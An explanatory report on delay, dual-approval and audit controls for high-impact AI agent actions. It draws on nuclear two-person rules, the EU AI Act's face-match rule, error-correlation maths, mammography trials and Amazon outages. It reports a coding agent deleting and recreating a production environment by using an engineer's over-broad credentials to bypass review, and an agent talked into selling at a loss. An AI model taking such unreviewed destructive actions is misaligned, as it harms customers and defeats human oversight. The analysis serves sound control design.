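# Mandatory delay and dual authorisation for high-impact AI actions

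## What the three controls are and which AI actions they would cover

Mandatory delay, dual authorisation and the recorded rationale are controls on actions that are hard or impossible to undo. A mandatory delay is a minimum time between proposing an action and carrying it out, which the proposer cannot shorten. Dual authorisation requires two separate parties to approve an action before it proceeds. A recorded rationale is the reason for an action or an approval, written down before anyone knows the outcome. Banks and armed forces used versions of these controls long before any AI system could act on its own. The controls are now relevant to AI because developers connect AI systems to databases, payment systems and servers, where a mistaken output can delete records or send money.

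### How a proposed action becomes a real one

An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools rather than only producing text. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as breaking a goal into sub-tasks, calling outside software, changing the state of other systems and adjusting the plan to the results. Their autonomy ranges from needing confirmation for every action to needing none. The finance agent in the paper's catalogue of uses takes data from a PDF invoice, checks it against the purchase order, sends it for approval and triggers the payment.

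Such a payment passes through four stages. First, the language model produces text that names a tool, a recipient and an amount. Software around the model then turns that text into a tool call, a message in a format that the bank's system accepts. Next, the bank's system checks the call's credentials, usually a secret key or token showing that the caller may move money from the account. Finally, the money moves. Until that last stage, the company can discard the request without losing any money.

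The strength of a control depends heavily on where it is applied. An instruction telling the agent to ask before paying more than $1,000 acts only on the model's output, and the model may not follow it. A block in the payment software or at the credentials works regardless of what the model writes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, recommends issuing credentials just in time for a high-impact action instead of giving the agent a permanent key. It also warns against checking permissions only once, when the system starts, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision to do something nobody had in mind. Approval binding addresses this problem by tying each approval to one exact action and a time limit, so that it lapses if the action changes or the time runs out. Approval to pay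 one supplier $400 today does not cover paying $4,000, paying another supplier, or making the same payment next month.

### What people confuse with what

An approval gate holds an action until an authorised person approves it. A veto window delays an action, then lets it go ahead unless someone stops it. If the reviewer doesn't respond, the gate blocks the action but the window lets it through, so a veto window is useless unless someone is monitoring it. A gate also holds up useful actions when the approver is absent.

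A cool-down is a mandatory delay that people use to test or observe before an action takes effect, since waiting alone catches no errors. They can use the time for counterfactual evaluation, which means estimating what would happen if the action went ahead, compared with not taking it or taking a different one. For example, before an agent deletes old customer accounts, an engineer can run the same selection but only count the matching accounts, and may find 40,000 when everyone expected 400.

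A recovery period differs from all of these because it starts after the action, as when a deleted file stays in a bin for thirty days. Unlike a delay, it helps even when nobody suspected a mistake beforehand, but only if the effect can be reversed. It cannot help once a stranger has read a password, for example.

A single approver with a checker is a weaker arrangement than dual authorisation. The checker examines the proposal and reports to the approver, who still decides alone. In dual authorisation, either party can block the action by withholding approval, as under the European Union's rule that two people verify certain face matches. The proposer does not count as one of the two, so if an agent proposes a payment and a manager approves it, the payment has only one authorisation.

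A second approver catches more of the bad actions the first one misses when their mistakes are less correlated. If each approver misses 10% of bad actions, both miss the same action 1% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, and 10% of the time when the second simply copies the first. More generally, if each has a miss rate p and their mistakes have a correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p), so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. Adding a second approver who judges separately also increases the number of sound actions wrongly refused. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of sound actions, and their refusals are unrelated, the pair refuses 9.75% of them.

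Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, is at least one source of correlated error among human approvers of AI proposals. Many systems also have an emergency override that skips the delay or the second approval in urgent cases. Whoever can declare an emergency then holds the power that the control was meant to divide.

The recorded rationale is for the post hoc audit, which examines, after the event, what people and systems did, who approved it and on what grounds. It does not stop any action by itself. Writing it before the action matters because someone who writes it afterwards already knows the outcome.

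### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The best-known precedent for dual authorisation is in nuclear weapons. Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then a think tank for the US Air Force, studied how a weapon might go off without orders. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed locks on the weapons and more use of sensors that would keep a warhead from firing without authorisation. Iklé later wrote, in a recollection reposted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that before 1957 one airman with access to a weapon could have set it off alone, and that his study had recommended keeping two people in charge of critical controls at all times.

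*Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) describes the rule that followed as requiring at least two people at many stages of operation and maintenance, not just for launching. Its stated purpose is to prevent a lone person from acting incorrectly or without authorisation, so it guards against both mistakes and malice.

The Minuteman III, a US missile kept in underground silos, applies this idea strictly. Two officers share a launch control centre. At one centre, Delta One, the two launch switches are 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service, which is too far for one person to turn both at once. Turning them together sends only one "launch vote". According to Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account, the missile needs votes from two separate crews, which makes four officers when both votes come from the ground. The second vote can also come from an airborne command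 centre.

Crews can also block a launch. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016) describes an inhibit command that prevents launch, which crews test on every missile every day using the real code. But a single crew cannot hold up a valid order, because, as Wiese explains, several centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. The Air Force wants the missile never to fire without the president's order and always to fire with it. The designers included the override because every extra veto helps prevent unauthorised launches but also makes it easier to block an authorised one.

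The Minuteman record also includes an enforced wait. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, quotes a 1962 manual on what to do when an alarm showed that a fault had already satisfied about half of the conditions for launch. The crew was to put the missile into calibration, which would prevent an inadvertent launch for roughly two hours and forty minutes. By his account, the Air Force could do little with that time except park a truck on the silo lid and hope that it would fall in and crush the missile.

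Blair also describes how the two-person rule weakened in practice. Officers slept on duty, in breach of the rule, and the Air Force ignored it. In 1977 it decided to permit naps, partly to relieve a smaller crew force. To compensate for having one fewer officer awake, it removed the unlock code from the launch centres, so that crews would receive it only with a launch order. Blair maintains that until then the code had been eight zeros, which every crew knew; the Air Force told Congress that such a code was never used to enable or launch a Minuteman. On either account, the 1977 change withheld a credential from the people who would carry out the action until they were ordered to act, just as an AI agent can be given a key only when it has approval.

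Dual control of nuclear weapons governs how an order is carried out, but one person still gives the order. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces the policy that only the US president can order nuclear use back to 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. A company that has two agents cross-check an instruction from a single employee has the same arrangement, and a bad instruction will still get through.

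### Which actions count as high-impact

A high-impact action is one that would cause large harm or is hard or impossible to undo. An action can easily meet one of these criteria without the other. Restarting a company's main server affects everybody for a few minutes, while an email containing a client's medical details can't be undone even though it affects only one person.

Likelihood also matters, though multiplying it by the size of the harm can mislead. A 1-in-100 chance of losing $1,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million both have an expected cost of $10, but a firm that can absorb many $1,000 losses might be put out of business by a single $1 million loss. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying agent actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. They list system resets, sending data out of a network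 and deleting critical records as actions where an error could do enough harm to justify a human checkpoint.

Sorting actions one at a time misses harm that builds up over many small actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and finished the month at a loss. Probably no sensible threshold would have required a second signature for any one of those sales.

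*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 (a database lookup) to 1 (transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon). The score reflects how reversible the change is, how many people or things it affects, and how quickly someone would have to reverse it, but not likelihood. The system adds up the scores, and once the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a human re-authorises it.

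The same arithmetic applies to an office agent that tidies a customer database. The scores below are invented for illustration, and the limit is 5.0.

| Action | Score each | Number of times | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a record | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Edit a record, keeping the old version | 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Merge two records and discard one | 0.1 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Email a customer | 0.25 | 10 | 5.0 |

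The agent stops after the tenth email, although no single step scored above 0.25. Groups of agents can also have a shared limit. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones each have a limit of 5.0, which would allow 40 in total, but the formation's limit is only 25.0. If every drone had used 3.2, each would be well within its own limit, but the total of 25.6 would exceed the formation's.

The budget has gaps. It counts actions that the agent has already executed, so an agent with a limit of 5.0 could take four fully irreversible actions, scored at 1 each, without a pause, and would stop only after the fifth. Sahoo requires agents to display their planned actions and projected use of the budget, which helps if the operator is watching, but the gravest actions still seem to need a gate on each one. The score of zero for database queries is also too low when the data are secret, because leaks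 often begin with a query.

The budget also fits oddly with the rest of the framework. Sahoo scores human control on six measures, one of which is the unspent share of the budget, and takes the lowest as the overall score. Below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. The office agent would cross that line at its eleventh merge, with 2.1 of its 5.0 spent, so it could never send the emails. The framework's low-budget alert would not have triggered by then, because it comes only when less than 30% remains. Sahoo says the measures still need to be calibrated, and the drone mission is a constructed scenario, so nobody yet knows what limits would suit real operations. He also notes that an enemy could restrict the drones without attacking them by feeding the system false data to lower the scores.

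### What six cyber security agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the 2026 guidance, the broadest official statement here on who should approve what. They recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and human approval in addition to agreement among the agents for high-stakes actions. Under the guidance, designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and should not delegate that decision to the agent. Otherwise, an agent could avoid human approval by classifying a deletion as routine.

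The moderate tier is the weak part. The agencies warn that one compromised agent can exploit the trust and consensus mechanisms that connect it to others, but in recommending approval by other agents they do not say how different those agents must be. Agents built on the same model, reading the same misleading document, may well make the same mistake, in which case the second approval adds very little. The vending machine provides a little evidence. For a later round, Anthropic improved the models and the oversight tools and added a second AI agent as "CEO". Results got much better in Anthropic's own offices, but Gardhouse and colleagues report that at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. This is one anecdote, and the second agent was more a manager than a formal approver, but it suggests that a supervising agent can do well among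 familiar users and fail among people who are trying to talk it into things.

The guidance is advisory and carries no penalties. The agencies describe it as general material and set no numerical threshold between moderate and high stakes. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is more cautious than the tiers suggest. An organisation that followed this advice strictly would rarely need the high-stakes tier.

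They set no waiting period for any action. The closest measure is a recommendation to quarantine requests to delete logs or audit records until a human has reviewed and approved them. This approval gate has no minimum time, so the reviewer may release a request as soon as they have read it.

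## Two people confirming a face match under the EU AI Act

The six agencies' guidance is only advice, but the European Union has put one form of dual authorisation for AI into binding law. Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, sets an approval gate for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. An organisation that uses such a system may not act or decide on the basis of an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

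### Which matches need two people

The rule applies to remote biometric identification. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system in this category must have the purpose of identifying people, do so without their active involvement, and compare their biometric data with a reference database. The rule can cover private users as well as the police. The Commission's examples include a stadium that checks footage of an incident against a database to find the offenders, and a broadcaster that searches its archive for public figures.

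The rule doesn't cover unlocking a phone with a face, because the phone only checks that the user is who they claim to be. It also doesn't cover following a man across several cameras by his red scarf, because the scarf isn't biometric data. Other exclusions are harder to defend, because the boundary depends on how the camera obtains the face and hardly at all on what a mistake would do to the person. The draft excludes custody photographs, even when police compare them with a whole database, because the suspect takes part in having the photograph taken. It also excludes a stadium gate that checks faces against a list of banned fans, because visitors step in front of the camera. A wrong match could have serious consequences in custody or keep an innocent fan out of the stadium, yet only one person would need to confirm it.

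The guidelines may still change, since the Commission published them for comment on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a companion document, says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

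Article 26(10) of the Act separately requires authorisation for the search itself. When police use recorded footage to search for a particular suspect, they must ask a court, or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, to authorise the search, either beforehand or up to 48 hours after starting. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. Authorising the search does not involve checking whether the face in the footage is the suspect's.

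The European Commission also reads Article 26(10) as not covering the first identification of a suspect. After a stabbing, for example, police don't need authorisation to run the attacker's face through national and EU databases to find out who he is. They do need it to trace where he went once they have identified him. The software is therefore most likely to bring an innocent person's name into the investigation at the step that needs no authorisation.

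### What the law leaves open

Under *Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people can belong to the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. The two-person requirement should cause no "unnecessary burden or delays", and it could be enough for the system's logs to record each verification automatically.

The Act does not define "separately", although most of the rule's value depends on it. On a strict reading, each person would compare the two images alone and record an answer before learning the other's. On a loose reading, the operator could click "confirm", a colleague could see that and click too, and the log would show two entries. The text doesn't clearly rule this out. It also allows both people to see the software's similarity score before they look at the faces. The operator may also have chosen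 the photograph and run the search, in which case they are confirming a match they helped propose.

Article 14(5) also sets no minimum time, so it requires dual authorisation without any mandatory delay. Two trained officers could confirm a match within a few seconds of each other, much as people click through software prompts out of habit, and the preamble's language about delay encourages quick confirmation.

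The Act requires high-risk AI systems to be supplied in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. But people who know about a bias can still be affected by it, and a sentence in a user manual might satisfy this duty.

Much will depend on the supplier, because Article 14 requires it either to build oversight measures into the system or to identify measures for the user to put in place. A supplier could build a system that shows each checker only the two photographs, without the score or the colleague's answer, and releases the match after two confirmations. Or it could just write "two people must confirm" in the instructions. A European technical standard on human oversight should eventually narrow the choice. According to Nannini and colleagues,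 it was a confidential working draft in early 2026, and the standards bodies aimed to finish it by the end of the year.

### When the rule starts to apply

No one has to follow Article 14(5) yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for this class of system. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not change the wording of the two-person rule.

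Even then, a system already on the market or in use before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private stadium could apparently keep using a system bought in 2027 indefinitely, with one person checking matches. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* gives AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as the Schengen Information System used by police and border guards, until 31 December 2030 if they were in place before 2 August 2027.

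### What a second checker adds

The earlier formula for two approvers missing the same bad action follows from the definition of correlation. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms a false match with probability *m*. Write X = 1 when the first checker makes this mistake and X = 0 otherwise, and Y for the second checker in the same way. Each variable has mean *m* and variance *m*(1 − *m*). The correlation between them is

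r = [P(both mistaken) − m²] / [m(1 − m)]

and rearranging gives

P(both mistaken) = m² + r·m(1 − m).

If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches (*m* = 0.2), the pair lets through 4% of them when their mistakes are unrelated (*r* = 0) and 12% when their mistakes are correlated at *r* = 0.5.

Wrongful refusals also depend on the correlation. If each person wrongly refuses a correct match with probability *f*, and these mistakes have the same correlation *r*, the pair refuses a correct match with probability 2*f* − *f*² − *r*·*f*(1 − *f*). The table uses invented figures to show what happens to 100 false matches and 1,000 correct ones when *m* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.1.

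| Who checks | False matches confirmed | Correct matches refused |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20 | 100 |
| Two people, r = 0 | 4 | 190 |
| Two people, r = 0.5 | 12 | 145 |
| Two people, r = 1 | 20 | 100 |

Adding a second person whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's prevents 16 false confirmations but causes 90 more wrongful refusals. Before counting staff time, that is worthwhile if a false confirmation does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. This may well be true for an arrest, but it probably isn't for a search for a missing child in railway station footage, because a wrong lead wastes an officer's time while refusing a correct match could lead to the child's death.

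The break-even point is the same at r = 0.5. The benefit of the second person is (1 − r)·m(1 − m) and the added refusals are (1 − r)·f(1 − f), so correlation reduces both by the same proportion, but it leaves the second person's salary unchanged.

The formula also shows that competence alone is a poor substitute for independence. If the checkers have different error rates, the chance that both are mistaken is m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]. If one checker is wrong 20% of the time and the other is an expert who is wrong 10% of the time, they let through 8% of false matches at r = 0.5. Two checkers who are each wrong 20% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated, let through 4%. The Act explicitly requires competence and training, but its only provision for independence is the word "separately".

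### How well people check face matches

Comparing photographs of strangers is harder than most people expect, and face-recognition software makes it harder by finding lookalikes. In a database of 5 million people, a system that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000 will return about 50 wrong candidates, all of whom will resemble the person in the photograph.

White, Dunn, Schmid and Kemp (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists that software had drawn from a large set of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. These results support the Act's requirement for training, but job experience may not be a substitute for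 it.

Seeing the machine's answer changes people's judgement too. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some saw a label saying a computer had judged the faces to be the same person or different people, some saw the same label attributed to a human, and others saw no label. The labels changed how much similarity the volunteers required before calling a pair a match, which shifted ratings by a full step on the scale, but didn't make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. A label attributed to a human had as much influence as one attributed to a computer, even though the volunteers trusted humans less.

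This effect matters for the loose reading of "separately". Every identification under Article 14(5) starts with the software declaring a match, which pushes both checkers towards "yes". That raises *m* and probably *r*. If the label raised each person's error rate from 20% to 30%, with *r* at 0.5, the pair would confirm 19.5% of false matches, about the same as one person who hadn't seen the label. A second checker who also sees the first one's answer is pushed twice. An easy remedy is to mix in pairs that the software has rejected, hide its answer, and collect both judgements before showing either person the other's. However, the experiment used volunteers with nothing at stake, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a police control room.

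Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar face matching*, found across four experiments that pairs who decided jointly were more accurate than individuals. Pairs mostly matched the accuracy of their better member, though on difficult items both members did better than they had alone. Some weaker members remained more accurate when they later worked by themselves. Article 14(5) doesn't describe joint discussion, however, and a confident partner who is wrong could presumably persuade the other. It seems sensible for the two people to answer separately first and discuss the match only if their answers differ. But Article 14(5) provides no procedure for disagreement, and the organisation can't act on the match without two confirmations.

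The best-known wrongful arrest after a face match shows that several people can check a match without checking it independently. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, software had matched a still from the shop's surveillance video to an old driving licence photograph. A detective put his picture in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video, not the theft. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. The software had selected him because he resembled the man in the video, so asking someone to judge the same resemblance from the same video was almost certain to repeat the mistake.

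Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match, or on a line-up that directly follows one, without evidence from another source. *Arrested by AI*, a *Washington Post* investigation from January 2025, counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States following face matches. Nobody knows how many false matches police officers caught before an arrest, so we can't tell from the count how often human checks work. In Williams's case, a second officer looking at the same two photographs would probably have helped less than one officer asking where he had been on the day of the crime.

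### Whether an AI could be the second checker

Article 14(5) requires two natural persons, so software can't legally take either place. The best evidence on whether it could do the job comes from breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how, in Germany and many other countries, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, with a consensus meeting if needed. The second radiologist, like the second person under the Act, is there to catch what the first one missed. But one radiologist's suspicion can send the images to the meeting, whereas one person's doubt under the Act stops a match.

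The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this kind of double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the software's findings.

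*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, counting the cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment. There were 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the other group, according to Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*. Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group (80%) and 262 of 355 in the other (74%). Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening*. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

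Newspapers reported the difference between 82 and 93 as a 12% reduction. Counts this small are compatible with anything from roughly 35% fewer missed cancers to 18% more, so the trial is much stronger evidence that AI-supported screening is no worse than that it misses fewer cancers. The trial also used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. In The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Gommers said the study does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI.

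MASAI is strong evidence that software can decide where a second human reader is worth having, but much weaker evidence for dropping the second person from face matches. The trial removed the second radiologist from examinations that the software gave lower scores, and kept two for those it scored 10, the most suspicious. A face match reaches a human because the software has flagged it, so the nearest equivalent in MASAI is an examination scored 10.

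ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, tested replacing radiologists with AI more directly. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results were within the margin for "no worse". *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* points out that the radiologists could not see the AI's results, so the software could not influence their judgement. A consensus meeting also considered examinations that only the AI had flagged, so humans still made the final decision.

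The mammography data can suggest how far human and machine mistakes overlap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an old and a new version of one commercial system on past examinations. With the new version, the share of cancers found at screening that got the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share for cancers that surfaced between screenings stayed at about 45%. The software therefore flagged nearly half of the cancers that the human readers hadn't caught, which makes it a useful second reader, but it failed far more often on these than on the cancers they had caught.

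If humans miss 26% of cancers, as in MASAI's control group, then with those shares the formula for unequal checkers gives an r of about 0.43 for the old version and 0.54 for the new. This estimate is rough because it mixes data from two countries and because some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent at screening. The upgrade made the software better at finding cancers that people already found, and by this estimate its mistakes became more like theirs.

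The evidence on faces is more encouraging. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates, Hu and colleagues (2018) combined ratings from people and algorithms that had judged the same difficult pairs separately. One forensic examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. In a live search, however, the algorithm has already picked the candidate, so running it again adds nothing. A different company's algorithm might help if it fails on different faces. The Act doesn't forbid an organisation from running one as an extra filter before the two people look.

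The evidence is less favourable for AI agents, whose proposed second approver is often another language model. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time; two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more mistakes in common, as did larger and more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

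The 60% figure describes which wrong answer the models give when both are wrong, so it is different from the r in the formula, which depends on how often they are wrong together. Benchmark questions also differ from decisions about whether to delete a database. But the pattern matters for the moderate-stakes tier in the six agencies' guidance, where agents approve each other's actions. An organisation that picks the two best models on the market may get a lower *m* and a higher r, and it can't tell how much the second approval helps without testing both models on the same bad proposals.

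### Whether police and border authorities should be exempt

Article 14(5) exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement, but only where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The only reason given in the preamble is the "specificities" of these areas, so supporters of the exemption have to supply the argument themselves.

A second check can take too long when a camera picks out a wanted man on a station platform two minutes before his train leaves, and a small border post may have only one trained officer on duty at night. Wrongful refusals also matter more here than in most settings. In the table above, two checkers with unrelated mistakes refused 190 correct matches where one refused 100, and some of the people they refused to match could be kidnappers. Police can often verify a match after stopping somebody by looking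 at a passport or taking fingerprints, so the first identification is less final than it sounds. The European Commission gives the example of software that returns a ranked list of candidates after a terrorist attack, and says that other evidence must corroborate the match.

However, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the preamble, the Act requires two people because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person. Those consequences are gravest when the organisation holding the match can detain or deport someone. A wrongly identified asylum seeker might lose much more than the afternoon a football fan would lose. The European Commission's *Recital 32* page also includes the Act's warning that technical inaccuracies in live identification by police can produce biased results and discriminatory effects. A full exemption could leave the first identification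 of a suspect without a judge's authorisation or a second person's confirmation.

The burden is also small. The two people can be colleagues, one can be the operator, and the software can record their checks. If no second officer is on site, someone at headquarters could compare the two photographs on a screen, though at night that still means paying somebody to be available.

Urgency is a good reason for an exemption, but only for a much narrower one than the Act permits. Most searches of recorded footage happen hours or days after a crime, when a second check would delay nothing important. For the man on the platform, a national law could let one officer make the stop and require a second person to confirm the match before the police detain him any longer. This could be modelled on Article 26(10) of the Act, which lets police begin an urgent search and seek authorisation within 48 hours.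 The limit would have to be much shorter for a person in a cell.

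## Second-person approval for coding agents at Amazon and after database deletions

The EU's two-person rule for face matches has no track record yet, but software companies have some experience of AI agents making changes that a second person should have approved. Many require a colleague to review a change before it reaches production, the live system that customers use. Coding agents, which write code and run commands for an engineer, can bypass this review without anyone intending it.

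### The Kiro incident in December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, had a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the *Financial Times* report that made this public. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" on which the service ran. This is a reasonable way to repair a test environment, which no customers use, but in production it can take the service down until the rebuild is finished.

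According to the *Financial Times*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It called AI's involvement a coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same issue.

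Employees also described a second outage, involving a different Amazon assistant, Q Developer. Amazon disputed which division had the outage. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the Kiro incident conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. In both, an engineer had too many permissions and an agent used them. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer who knew that customers were using the system would probably have tried a smaller repair first. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates. Calling the incident a user error does little to weaken the case for a second approver, whose job is to catch such errors.

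### How an agent escapes a rule written for people

A two-person rule for software usually covers one route into production, in which an engineer writes a change, a colleague reviews it, and automated software installs it. Some engineers can also use their own credentials to alter the live system by hand in an emergency. This direct route is tolerable because engineers know they should rarely use it and usually know which system they are logged in to.

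An agent working in the engineer's session uses the engineer's credentials. When it sends a command to delete an environment, the access system checks only whether those credentials allow deletion. They do, so the deletion goes ahead without anyone breaking in or switching off a safeguard. The command never passes through the review software, and the access system cannot distinguish an agent's command from a person's.

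Kiro asks the engineer for authorisation by default, but this only partly closes this gap, because only one person has to approve and people who see many such requests tend to approve most of them.

Giving the agent its own account is better, because the company can then deny that account the right to delete anything in production. But a separate account can also weaken the two-person rule, which review software often enforces by checking that the author and the approver have different accounts. If the agent is the author, the engineer who told it what to write can approve the change without anyone else looking at it. The rule therefore has to bar both the agent and the person directing it from approving the change.

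After the December incident, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access. A check on access applies to both the engineer and the agent, but its strength depends on how closely the approval is tied to a specific action. If a colleague approves an hour of access to investigate a fault, rather than one exact command, the agent could delete the environment five minutes later without anyone else knowing. Amazon didn't specify in its statement which kind of approval it requires.

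### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site then had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Financial Times* reporting recounted in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* (Roytburg, 2026). Some details of two became public. In one, on 2 March, the site showed wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, drawing on internal documents obtained by *Business Insider*, reported about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and named Amazon's assistant Q as one of the triggers.

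The 5 March outage lasted about six hours. CNA's *Amazon says it fixed issue that led to website outage for thousands* reported the same day that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". According to the internal documents, the outage lost Amazon 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times the figure for 2 March, and someone had deployed a production change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. If so, Amazon already required approval for this change, but its systems didn't block deployment without it. A new rule for AI-assisted work might not have prevented the deployment.

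Amazon said in a public correction that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But Fortune (2026) reported that CNBC and the *Financial Times* had both seen internal documents whose first version partly blamed changes made with generative AI for a trend of incidents. Someone took that point out before managers met on 10 March to discuss the outages.

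The removal doesn't prove much, because the author could have been correcting a mistake or hiding something embarrassing. Both accounts could be true, since Amazon's correction covers incidents from a single week, while the trend in the document went back to the third quarter of 2025. The phrase "AI-written code" is also narrow, because it leaves out code that a person wrote on an AI tool's bad advice.

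A second reviewer could easily have missed the wiki mistake. The change would have looked like an engineer's ordinary work, and a reviewer who checked it against the same wiki, or asked the same tool, would have found no discrepancy. To catch the mistake, they would have needed to know from experience that the wiki was out of date. This is a reason to choose senior reviewers, but only if they rely on their own knowledge.

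### What Amazon adopted

The most widely reported response was a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code after a* presented it as fact, following the *Financial Times*. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied it to Fortune. Amazon's public correction also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. Managers may have proposed the rule and dropped it, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it ever took effect.

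There is better evidence for a 90-day "code safety reset", which *Business Insider* reported from internal documents. It covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, meaning those that can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Directors and vice-presidents had to audit changes to production code in their organisations, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages linked to AI coding*. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, said the measures were temporary and called them "controlled friction".

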